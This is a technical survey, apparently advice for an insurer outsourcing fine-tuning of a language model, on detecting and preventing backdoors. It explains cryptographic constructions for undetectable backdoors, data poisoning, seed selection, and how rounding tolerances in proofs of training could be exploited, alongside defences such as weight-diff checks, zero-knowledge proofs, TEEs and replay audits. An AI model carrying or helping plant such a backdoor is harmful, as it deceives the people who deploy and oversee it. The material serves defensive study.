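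If the provider delivers full weights, the insurer first has to subtract the right revision of the base model. If the provider started from a different revision, the lists will mostly describe the difference between the two base models, which would at least show that the provider had departed from the job specification. If the insurer ordered LoRA at rank 16 and the provider merged the adapter into the weights, the difference for each changed matrix should have at most 16 substantial parts, plus some rounding noise. Matrices outside the agreed layers should be identical to the originals. The insurer can't check full fine-tuning this way, because every weight may legitimately change.

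In both cases, the insurer can keep using the comparison after it accepts the model. *Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, flags inputs that activate the main directions of ΔW unusually strongly. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that, on earlier backdoored models, the method stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false alarm rate below 1%. For the insurer, that could mean up to two false alarms on a day with 200 letters, few enough for a claims handler to check easily.

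With API access only, the insurer can't compute ΔW or see activations. It could use Diff Mining if the service returned a score for every possible next token, but not if it returned only text or the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Otherwise, the insurer can only test the model's behaviour, and it could adapt a test from Lelle's study. Lelle put 21 different phrases in front of the same malicious prompts and checked whether one phrase changed the verdicts much more often than the average phrase did.

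This test separated his poisoned and clean adapters perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger, even if the trigger wasn't among them. When no phrases were similar, it caught 25 of 30 poisoned adapters. The threshold also worked on the 7-billion-weight model, unlike the threshold for the weights. But with a different trigger, the test failed completely when none of the phrases resembled it. The insurer could try names, towns, policy types and stock phrases in front of its letters, but it would again be guessing at the trigger.

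## Mathematical limits on finding a hidden backdoor

If an insurer finds nothing with these methods, a better test may not help. For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that no practical test can find a well-made backdoor, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

### The bank and its loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the first proofs of this kind. It describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier to approve or reject loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it kept back and finds it accurate. The company can still sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that guarantees approval by making a tiny change to an application, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

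In their definition, the dishonest trainer produces a classifier and a secret key. With the key, it can alter an input slightly and reverse the classifier's decision. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A flags backdoored and honest classifiers almost equally often:

| P[A flags a backdoored classifier] − P[A flags an honest one] | ≤ ε

Here ε must shrink faster than any power of 1/n as the security parameter n (roughly the key length) grows. Black-box undetectability requires this for tests that can only send inputs and read answers, while white-box undetectability requires it even for tests that can read all the weights and the training data.

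### Why queries can't find a signed trigger

The black-box theorem applies to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which phones use to check that an update comes from the manufacturer. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes another. Anyone can check a signature with the published key, but only someone with the secret key can create one.

The dishonest trainer builds a signature check into the classifier, which treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it answers normally.

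The bank would see a difference only if it submitted an application with a valid signature, which it would have to forge. A test that could do this efficiently would break the signature scheme. The proof therefore assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Anyone who learns an ordinary trigger phrase can use it, but a signature is valid only for the application it was made for. An employee who saw a hundred signed applications still couldn't sign a new one.

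Someone who reads the weights may recognise the signature check but still can't find an input that triggers it. Retraining may not remove the check, because in most natural versions the gradients for its weights are exactly zero.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. One concerns random Fourier features, a method for training a network with a single hidden layer. The network computes

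h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

where x is the input. The trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the weights wᵢ.

A dishonest trainer draws each gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, which depends on a secret key k. The product gᵢ · k is then almost exactly a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an input shifts the angle of every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. The sum changes sign too, so a rejection becomes an approval.

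Without k, telling these numbers from ordinary random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. That proof assumes it is hard to detect a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy variables, a problem called sparse PCA.

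In both cases the trainer uses the agreed data and follows the agreed algorithm, apart from how it draws the random numbers. It could give the bank a valid proof that it executed every step correctly, even though the classifier has a backdoor. Such a proof is enough only if the bank also knows that the random numbers were really random.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) needed only two standard scientific software libraries to build the Fourier backdoor. Their statistical tests of the weights and the model's behaviour found no difference from clean models. This result covers only the tests they ran. The claim that every efficient test fails still depends on the lattice assumption, and they didn't try to reproduce that part of the argument.

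However, the key may give its holder little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations of the Fourier model than the key provides. The key is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover it by subtracting one from the other.

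### Hiding a backdoor from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction, from July 2026, gives the key's holder a provable advantage and works for deep networks. The networks have to meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of Gaussian random numbers, which compresses n input values to a smaller number m. Training never changes A.
2. The remaining layers together are bi-Lipschitz. The distance between two of their outputs always stays between two fixed multiples of the distance between the corresponding inputs, so these layers can't merge different inputs or greatly magnify small differences.
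3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The dishonest trainer creates A together with a secret list z of +1s and −1s for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the network gives x and x + z nearly the same output, even though the two inputs are far apart and differ in every value. The 2022 backdoors have the opposite effect, turning a small change in the input into a different answer. If an insurer used such a network to compare photos of damage, someone with z might be able to alter a photo with almost no effect on the network's output.

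The whole-number constraint keeps z secret. Every matrix that compresses its input maps some directions to zero, and ordinary linear algebra finds them quickly if fractions are allowed. Finding one made of small whole numbers appears infeasible, again because of the hardness of lattice problems.

The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest gap that any test can achieve between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1. Ignoring the other factors, a test that flags 5% of honest models would flag at most 15% of backdoored ones, however much computing power it used.

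Bogdanov and colleagues also show that a simple test, adding up the squares of all the numbers in A, comes close to this limit. In the example, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, but either total typically varies by about 1,400 by chance, so testing one matrix reveals very little.

The holder's advantage grows roughly as 2 to the power n/m. In an experiment with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted z brought the first layer's output almost 200 million times closer to zero than the best of three search algorithms did. But z was so effective that the statistical guarantee no longer applied. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests might still fail in such cases, but they haven't proved it.

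Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. A simple classifier using the network's output reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for linear models, so the constraints still allow useful learning. However, the first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 values, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. At that size the theorem guarantees little secrecy, and they leave a precise estimate for later work.

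### How far the theorems reach

| Backdoor | Tests it withstands | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature (2022) | Efficient tests that only send queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Fourier features (2022) | Efficient tests that read all the weights | One hidden layer of cosine units | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network (2022) | Efficient tests that read all the weights | One hidden layer of ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard |
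| Compressing first layer (2026) | All tests that read the weights, up to a gap of about √(m/n) | Deep networks under the three constraints | None for secrecy; lattice problems for the holder's advantage |

None of the white-box theorems covers the insurer's job, in which a provider fine-tunes a base model the insurer chose. That model is a standard transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. How far the theorems apply to this job has to be inferred from their proofs.

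These proofs are hard to apply to fine-tuning mainly because they assume the trainer hides the secret in a large set of random weights that it draws and then leaves unchanged. In this case, the base weights already exist, and the insurer can download them. Fine-tuning adds randomness mainly through the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the adapter.

LoRA's matrix A is a less promising hiding place than it first appears. It usually starts as random numbers and, at rank 16, compresses 4,096 values to 16, so √(m/n) would be only about 0.06. But training then changes A. Its inputs are also fractional numbers from inside the model, so the directions it discards can be found with linear algebra. And the base model's own matrix still processes what A discards, so two inputs that A maps to the same values can still produce different answers.

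The triggers don't transfer easily to language models either. They work by adding numbers to the input, which makes sense for pixels, but a language model's input numbers are only labels for tokens, and adding 1 to a label selects an unrelated token. A transformer also isn't generally bi-Lipschitz. Many different letters lead to the same decision to pay, so anyone can find two inputs with the same answer, and being able to do so is of little use.

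The signature backdoor applies best to outsourced fine-tuning. If the insurer has only API access, the provider can run the signature check as ordinary software beside the model and return any answer it chooses when a letter passes. No practical set of test letters would reveal this. If the provider has to deliver weights for an agreed transformer design, it must build the check into those weights, where the insurer could look for it.

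Researchers have tried to bring the theorems closer to practical models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that one group built cryptographic functions into a transformer language model so that nobody without the key can trigger the backdoor, even with access to the weights. However, the construction doesn't fully hide the backdoor's presence. Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to some neural networks and language models by using a very heavy form of program scrambling. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this remains far from practical and that even the honest models in that work must contain scrambled programs.

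Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study a setting closer to that of a provider that starts from existing weights. They put backdoors into pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, by changing the final layers and adding random noise to hide the change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the backdoors worked more than 93% of the time and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Later fine-tuning sometimes weakened the backdoors, but not reliably.

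Their proof shows that the backdoored model is hard to distinguish from the original model with noise added, not from the original itself. They argue that the comparison is fair because the noise doesn't change what the clean model does. But an insurer that holds the base weights can subtract them from the delivered weights and see the noise. If it ordered a rank-16 adapter, noise spread over a whole matrix would break the rank limit. This would show that the provider had departed from the job specification, but not that it had planted a backdoor. Nobody has established whether such noise would stand out from the legitimate changes made by full fine-tuning.

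### Fixing the randomness

A dishonest provider can benefit from choosing the random numbers even without a cryptographic construction. It could run the insurer's job 20 times, each with a different seed, and deliver the model whose mistakes benefit the provider most. Each run would be correct, so a proof of correct execution would not reveal the selection.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies for tampered randomness. The customer can supply the random numbers, the provider can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. The insurer and provider could also generate a seed jointly. Each would send the other the hash of a secret random number, and then both would reveal their numbers and combine them into the seed. They should do this after settling the specification, so that neither can adjust the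 settings to suit the seed.

If the specification is also strict enough that all honest runs produce identical files, a white-box backdoor can't be undetectable in the formal sense, because the insurer could repeat the job and compare the files.

This protects a customer that buys only computing power. If the insurer also pays the provider to choose the method and settings, there may be no agreed algorithm to check against. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this harder case open. Fixed randomness also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the base model or the letters.

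### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer can also try to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that sets off the backdoor. A provider that knows how much noise the customer will use can design the backdoor to need a larger change. More noise also makes the model's ordinary answers worse.

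*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a further weakness of averaging a model's answers over nearby inputs. A provider that wants to control the answer to one particular input can also corrupt the answers to all the inputs near it, so that the average is wrong too. The paper's own alternative is meant to remove a backdoor without having to detect it, which the researchers compare to washing your hands to remove germs you can't see.

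They start from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits) but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute 340 + 125, the user picks a random number, such as 512, and has the program compute 340 + 512 and 125 − 512. The correct answers are 852 and 613. The user then has the program add these, which should give 465, the correct sum. If the errors fall at random, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

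The program never receives the original question, so a false answer planted for that question has no effect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work for machine-learning models when the true answers nearly follow certain simple rules, such as a linear or polynomial formula. These methods need only black-box access and assume nothing about the model that the customer can't check. The researchers also show that no secure method can work for every kind of data.

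An insurer might be able to use this for a model that estimates repair costs from a few measurements, if the true costs are nearly linear in those measurements. It can't do the same with claim letters, because nobody knows how to turn one letter into several random letters whose correct assessments together determine the correct assessment of the original.

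## Cryptographic proofs and protected hardware

The insurer can also ask the provider for evidence about the training itself. The provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that it carried out the computation correctly. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and can sign a statement identifying the code it runs.

### What a proof of fine-tuning establishes

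A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For fine-tuning, the statement is that certain weights result from training the agreed base model on the agreed dataset with the agreed settings. The provider proves that it knows weights θ₀ … θ_T and batches B₀ … B_T₋₁ for which

H(θ₀) = h₀, θₖ₊₁ = Step(θₖ, Bₖ) for every k, and H(θ_T) = h_T

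Here h₀ is the hash of the base model, h_T is the hash of the delivered model, and Step is one training step with the agreed settings. The provider also proves that every example in every batch belongs to the committed dataset.

An honest provider can always produce such a proof, while a dishonest one has a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The insurer learns nothing except that the statement is true. The proof is most useful when the base model is proprietary, because it gives the insurer evidence about weights it will never see. With an open model, the main benefit is that the insurer doesn't have to repeat the training.

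Systems with similar names can prove different things. *ZKLoRA* (2025) proves that an adapter works with a given base model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines a proof of training as a proof that committed weights reach a claimed value of the training objective, such as the loss, on declared texts. The insurer could use that proof to confirm a test result for a model it can't inspect, but the proof wouldn't show which steps the provider ran.

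### From training steps to one proof

A complete system has five stages, as Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe them. For the insurer's job, they would look like this:

1. **Commit.** The two sides fix the base model, the letters and the settings. Software hashes each letter together with its assessment, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. With 20,000 letters this takes 15 rounds, so the provider can later show that a letter belongs to the dataset by supplying 15 hashes.
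2. **Choose the batches.** Software picks the letters for each step. Either both sides compute the choice from a shared seed, or the provider keeps it secret and proves only that the letters belong to the dataset.
3. **Prove each step.** Proof systems handle additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so software has to translate the forward pass, the gradients and the optimizer's update into equations of this kind, called constraints. The provider then proves that its numbers satisfy them. Each proof includes the hashes of the weights before and after the step, so the provider can't skip a step or change the weights in between.
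4. **Join the proofs.** A new proof shows that two earlier ones are valid and that the second starts where the first ended. Doing this in pairs reduces 3,750 proofs to one in 12 rounds.
5. **Verify.** The insurer checks the final proof against the hashes and settings from the first stage.

Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the computation. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the sumcheck protocol, in which the provider claims a value for one sum that covers the whole product. In each round, the provider sends a short polynomial and receives a random number, which halves the number of terms still in question. After 36 rounds, only one random point remains to check.

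Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so a false claim survives only if one of the random numbers happens to hit such a point. The chance of this is at most

(number of rounds × highest degree of the polynomials) / (number of possible random values)

There are about 2²⁵⁴ possible values, so the chance is negligible. In practice, the provider computes the "random" numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so the insurer doesn't have to take part in each round.

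### Why the arithmetic is expensive

Matrix multiplication suits this method well, but language models also use functions that don't reduce to additions and multiplications. One is softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. Liao and colleagues handle it with public tables of correct inputs and outputs. The provider proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a table, without revealing the pair.

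A table of every possible input would be far too large, so the system splits each input into parts. In decimal digits, for example,

e^(−0.345) = e^(−0.3) × e^(−0.04) × e^(−0.005)

so three tables of ten entries can replace one table of 1,000. VeriLoRA uses five parts and a table of 65,536 entries for each. The provider has to prove that it split the input correctly, looked up every part and multiplied the results. A 500-token letter produces up to 256 million softmax inputs in a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, a common design at 8 billion weights. The gradient calculation needs further proofs of the same kind.

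Differences in number formats also make proofs take more computation. GPUs train models with floating-point numbers, which can represent both very large and very small values. Proof systems use whole numbers, so the software multiplies every value by a fixed scale, such as 2¹⁴ = 16,384, and rounds the result. With this scale, 0.5 becomes 8,192 and 0.25 becomes 4,096. Their product, 33,554,432, has been scaled twice, so the software divides it by 16,384 to get 2,048, which represents 0.125. The provider must also prove that it rounded correctly and that no number exceeded the permitted range.

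Akgül and colleagues use 14 binary digits after the point by default, which rounds anything below about 0.00003 to zero. AdamW's running average of squared gradients can easily be smaller than that. More digits make the proofs slower, but Akgül and colleagues say that larger models may need 20 to keep AdamW stable.

### VeriLoRA's measurements

Liao and colleagues describe VeriLoRA as the first zero-knowledge proof system for LoRA fine-tuning. They published an earlier version as *zkLoRA* (2025), with the same measurements of proof performance. They tested six Llama and OPT models with 3 to 13 billion weights on an NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory.

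Each measurement covers one training step on a single example. Proving the step took from 122 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B to 249 seconds for OPT 13B, and verifying it took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. Computing the cryptographic commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The commitments were 136 to 233 MB, and Liao and colleagues give no separate size for the rest of the proof.

An ordinary LoRA step on the 3-billion-weight model took 0.89 seconds, so proving it took about 137 times as long, or 312 times as long with the commitments included. Liao and colleagues put the slowdown at about a factor of 1,000, but their own figures for this model give a smaller one.

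It isn't clear which ratio applies to a long job. The 2026 paper describes the commitments as covering the model's weights. LoRA leaves nearly all of the weights unchanged, so the provider might need to commit to most of them only once. But in 2025 Liao and colleagues described the same commitments as covering all relevant intermediate computations, which change at every step.

The insurer's three epochs involve 60,000 passes over individual letters. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of passes, the proofs for the 3-billion-weight model would take about 85 days on one GPU, or 193 days with new commitments for every letter. The insurer's larger model would take longer. The provider could divide the work among many GPUs, but the bill would still be much higher than for ordinary training. VeriLoRA doesn't combine its proofs into one, so the insurer would need at least 31 hours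 to verify them all.

The system also covers less than the insurer would probably order. It trains adapters for only one weight matrix in each layer. Its protocol lists a learning rate but no other optimizer settings, which suggests that it proves the simple update rule, not AdamW.

Proving times may fall quickly. Liao and colleagues cite a system that proves a run of GPT-2, a model with 117 million weights, in under 25 seconds, 185 to 279 times faster than earlier work. That proof covers only the use of a model, and a proof of training would also have to cover the gradients and weight updates.

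### A preprint with much lower costs

Akgül and colleagues' preprint, from October 2025, reports a system that includes AdamW and joins the proofs. Its measurements are hard to reconcile with VeriLoRA's:

| | VeriLoRA | Akgül and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Six named models, 3 to 13 billion weights | Not named |
| Examples in one step | 1 | 64, of up to 2,048 tokens each |
| Hardware | One 80 GB GPU | Two to four 80 GB GPUs |
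| Proving time per step | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 16.8 s at rank 8, 31.2 s at rank 16 |
| Verification | 1.9–3.7 s per step | 0.18 s for the whole run |
| Size | 136–233 MB for the commitments | 4.1 MB for the final proof |
| Ordinary step, for comparison | 0.89 s for the 3-billion-weight model | Not given |

At 31.2 seconds per step, the insurer could have a proof of all 3,750 steps in about 33 hours, plus time to join the proofs. Akgül and colleagues report that joining 10,000 proofs took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. The arithmetic approximations raised the model's perplexity by only 2% to 3%.

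The system can also enforce limits on the data. Before training, someone labels each example with its source, licence and category, and these labels become part of the dataset commitment. The provider then proves that

(number of examples used from each category in an epoch) ≤ (agreed limit for that category)

without revealing which examples it used. In one set of limits, an epoch could include up to 600 medical and 900 financial examples. Akgül and colleagues found no violations in any of their runs. The insurer could use such a quota to limit how many letters about injuries enter an epoch.

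A quota counts labels, though, without checking whether they are correct, so a poisoned letter labeled as an ordinary car claim counts as one. A limit also doesn't show that the provider used enough data. For that, the insurer would want the batches to come from a shared seed, so it can check which letters belong in each step.

There are good reasons to doubt the preprint's speed figures. Its rank-8 result is about 460 times faster per training example than VeriLoRA's fastest proof, and using four GPUs would explain only a factor of four. A very small base model could explain more of the gap, but the preprint names neither the model nor the proof software. Its estimate of the work required includes the trained weights and the attention calculations but omits the frozen layers, which every example also passes through. In VeriLoRA, the forward and backward passes account for almost all of the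 proving time, while the adapter's update takes a fraction of a second.

The preprint also uses 10,000 steps in its overhead figure for joining an epoch, but one pass over 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps. By default, the check on each updated weight allows for approximation errors of at least 0.003. At a common LoRA learning rate of 0.0002, AdamW usually moves a weight by no more than about 0.0002 in one step. If the software works as described, a provider could therefore replace the honest update with a larger one of its own and still get a valid proof.

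Akgül and colleagues reply that nobody can exploit the tolerance because the system enforces it at every step. But enforcing it at each step doesn't stop permitted deviations from adding up over thousands of steps. Akgül and colleagues also report that the system rejected altered learning rates, which shows that it checks the settings but doesn't show that the tolerance is safe.

These speed and security claims come from a single preprint that apparently no one has independently replicated. The design is a useful description of what a full system would have to do, but the insurer shouldn't plan on 33 hours of proving until someone else has reproduced the results on a named model.

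### What protected hardware can attest

A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids most of the extra computation that a cryptographic proof requires by running the training program normally in a protected part of the machine. The processor keeps out other software, including the operating system, and many designs also encrypt the protected memory. The customer has to trust the manufacturer instead of checking a mathematical proof.

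Remote attestation lets the insurer find out what is running there. When the program starts, the hardware hashes its code and initial settings to produce a value called a measurement. The hardware then signs a report containing this measurement with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The insurer should check four things:

- The signature leads back to the manufacturer.
- The measurement matches the program it expects, and debugging is off.
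- The firmware is up to date.
- The report contains a random number the insurer has just sent, so the provider can't reuse an old report.

If everything matches, the insurer can send its letters encrypted so that only this program can read them.

The measurement doesn't cover files the program loads later, so the program must hash the base model, the letters and the finished weights, and include those hashes in a signed statement. The insurer also needs to know what the measured program does, because the signature would be valid even if the program secretly added poisoned examples. The insurer could inspect the source code, build the program itself and check that the measurement matches, or rely on an auditor to do this.

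Researchers have published physical attacks that intercept traffic between the processor and its memory, and Intel and AMD exclude this kind of attack from their guarantees.

### Fitting the training into a TEE

Jin and colleagues consider it impractical to run whole fine-tuning jobs for large models inside TEEs. Training needs memory for gradients, the optimizer's averages and intermediate results as well as the weights, and large jobs spread all of this over many GPUs or machines. TEE support also varies between types of AI chip. Their system, AFTUNE, therefore trains outside the TEE and later checks samples of the run inside it.

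The insurer's job is much smaller than the ones they consider. Full fine-tuning of 8 billion weights with AdamW takes about 96 GB, not counting intermediate results, assuming two bytes each for weights and gradients and four bytes for each of AdamW's two running averages. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 16 GB and the adapter adds little.

Early versions of Intel's SGX, a TEE for ordinary processors, reserved only 128 MB for all protected programs together. Some later server processors allow up to 512 GB each, so memory alone no longer rules out this job. Speed might still rule it out, because ordinary processors train language models far more slowly than GPUs.

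Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs offer confidential computing, which extends the protection from the processor to the GPU. The insurer then has to check signed reports for both. An 80 GB GPU should have room for the LoRA job, but full fine-tuning would need more memory or a way to move data in and out of the GPU's memory.

Much of the extra time comes from encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the GPU. A LoRA job that keeps its weights on one GPU has little to transfer except the letters, so it should slow down less than a job spread over several GPUs. Before agreeing on a price, the insurer could ask the provider to time a few hundred steps with the protection on and off.

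Akgül and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 6% from using a TEE, but this figure doesn't apply to training inside a TEE, because they ran the heavy arithmetic outside it. Their TEE ran the software that selects examples and prepares the proofs. The TEE shows that this software is unaltered, and the zero-knowledge proof shows that the training arithmetic is correct.

### Secret data and correct training

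The provider needs to see the letters to create a zero-knowledge proof, although the name can suggest otherwise. The proof can hide the letters from an outside auditor, or a proprietary model's weights from the insurer.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hide the insurer's letters from the provider if the program running in it never sends them out in readable form. But secrecy doesn't guarantee correct training. The program could keep every letter secret and still run one epoch instead of three, and the insurer would discover this only by checking what the program does.

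Neither kind of evidence about training shows which model later answers the insurer's requests. The insurer would need a separate proof for each answer or a host that runs the model in a TEE. Proving answers is still very slow. Jin and colleagues cite up to 15 minutes of extra work per token for a 13-billion-weight model.

### Valid proofs of bad models

A proof or signed statement refers to whatever files the parties committed to. If the provider creates the commitment to the base model, the insurer must confirm that it matches the agreed model. The insurer can check this itself for an open model, but for a proprietary one it has to rely on a value the owner published before the job. For the same reason, the insurer should create the commitment to its own letters.

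Even a commitment to the right files doesn't verify their contents. If someone poisoned 90 of the assessments before the insurer hashed them, or the base model came with a backdoor, the provider can still produce a valid proof for a bad model. It can also do so with tampered random numbers if the job specification doesn't control how the provider draws them.

A zero-knowledge proof can make poisoned data harder to find, because an auditor who sees only the proof can't read the letters and notice that 90 of them recommend payment for no good reason. Someone who can read the dataset still has to inspect it before the insurer commits to it.

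## Recording the training run and replaying parts of it

Repeating a small part of the training takes much less computation than producing a cryptographic proof of all of it. The provider saves checkpoints as it trains and sends the insurer a hash of each one. After the run, a checker picks a few stretches of training at random, restores the checkpoint before each stretch, runs the same steps on the same letters, and compares the result with what the provider recorded.

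The provider has to hand over all the hashes before it learns which stretches the checker will pick. Otherwise, it could train those stretches honestly and cheat on the rest.

Short stretches are also easier to compare than whole runs. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, points out that two runs done honestly from different random starting weights end in different, equally valid models. But replaying a few steps from a committed checkpoint, with a committed sequence of batches, gives the same result each time apart from rounding.

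Proof-of-Learning, an early system of this kind from 2021, recorded intermediate weights and the examples in each batch so that a verifier could replay selected updates. Rounding made even honest replays differ slightly from the record, so the verifier had to accept small differences. Later researchers showed that a dishonest trainer could exploit this tolerance to forge a record.

### Why two honest machines disagree

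Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

A GPU splits a large sum among thousands of threads, and different types of GPU split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software and random seed. Repeated runs on the same type gave identical results, but the weights from different types drifted further apart as training went on. An honest provider could therefore fail a hash comparison if the customer replayed the training on a different type of GPU.

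The simplest remedy is to replay the steps on the same type of GPU, with the same software and settings that make the arithmetic repeatable. Xia and colleagues did this for LoRA training of three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and all 2,100 replayed steps matched the originals bit for bit. For a 7-billion-weight model, training with repeatable arithmetic and full recording took 13% to 50% longer than ordinary training. Nearly all of the extra time came from the repeatable arithmetic. The slowdown was smallest for texts of about 500 tokens, the length of the insurer's letters.

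Su and colleagues consider bit-for-bit replay hard to deploy in optimised training systems. Their system compares gradients and accepts differences up to a limit set by experiment. Xia and colleagues object that any such tolerance lets a dishonest provider accumulate small changes that each pass the check. For a LoRA job that fits on one GPU, the insurer can reasonably insist on bit-for-bit replay, but this may be harder for a job spread over many machines.

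### Exact replay on a different type of GPU

An independent auditor may not have the provider's type of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues make exact replay possible across different types. Both sides compute in a more precise number format than the finished model needs, such as 64 bits instead of 32, and round after each layer. The GPUs' results differ only in the last digits, so rounding usually removes the difference.

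Rounding doesn't always remove the small differences between GPUs. If one GPU gets 2.3001 and the other 2.3002, both round to 2. But 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 rounds to 3, and a few such cases are enough to make the runs diverge. The provider therefore logs whether it rounded up or down whenever a value is close to such a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way. For other values, the auditor ignores the log, because copying the direction could cause errors. For example, if the provider rounded 2.0001 down to 2 and the auditor got 1.9999, rounding down would give 1.

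The provider also hashes the weights at each checkpoint and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. If the insurer suspects a problem, the auditor repeats the whole run and computes the hashes the same way. If the auditor's combined hash matches the provider's, the training was correct. If not, the provider and auditor compare the two hashes that were combined to produce it, follow the earlier one that differs, and repeat this until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree.

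This is a binary search. With 3,750 steps and a checkpoint every five, there are 750 checkpoints, so the search takes about ten comparisons. A judge then needs to repeat only five steps to see which side is right. A provider that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit. Srivastava and colleagues call the scheme optimistic because nobody repeats the training unless someone challenges it.

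They tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and on GPT-2, a language model. Every pair of GPU types produced identical weights. The table shows the cost of one training step.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Provider, with rounding and logging | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed rounding log | 91–96 MB | 18–20 MB |

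Saving GPT-2's weights at every step, as Proof-of-Learning might require, would take 2.78 GB per step, about 140 times as much space as the log.

The log would still be large for the insurer's job. If its size grows with the number of tokens, the number of layers and their width, an 8-billion-weight model would need about 4 GB per step, or 15 TB for the whole run. Almost all of that would go unused, because the auditor in the tests had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. However, nobody knows how to predict which values will need correcting.

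A dishonest provider that knows the auditor's GPU could also choose its rounding to favour one outcome, but it would have little room to do so. On average, the weights from two GPU types were 1.1 apart, compared with 133.2 when the researchers changed the order of the data. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the provider couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice this way, but leave a full analysis for later work.

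The auditor needs the letters, the weights and enough computing power to repeat the whole job, so the method suits disputes better than routine checks. If the model is proprietary, the insurer could only use an auditor the provider is willing to show the weights to.

### Sending the same steps to several providers

Jia and colleagues' method, RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect), avoids exact comparison by having several providers do the same short piece of training. A main provider trains the model in short stretches called sub-runs. For some of these, the customer sends the same starting weights, data and settings to other providers and compares all the models that come back. Honest providers should return similar models, and a backdoored model should stand out.

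RTTD compares the models' behaviour using a measure called Zest, which hides parts of some reference examples, records how each model's answers change and condenses the pattern into a list of numbers. The distance between two models is the distance between their lists. A direct comparison of the weights was easier to fool, because a provider could use a very low learning rate and stay close to the honest models. Attackers who knew Zest's reference examples and optimised against them still didn't get close enough to pass.

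RTTD computes the distance between every pair of models and finds the tightest cluster of distances, which it assumes comes from pairs of honest providers. It then uses a statistical test to check whether the main provider's distances fit that cluster.

In the main experiments, 8 of 16 simulated providers each planted a different backdoor. Over 15 runs, RTTD judged 239 of 240 providers correctly, or 99.6%. It caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one honest one. The paper's abstract gives 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified, but it is the share of all providers judged correctly. In a small test with the language model BERT, trained to sort news articles, RTTD judged all five providers correctly, including two malicious ones.

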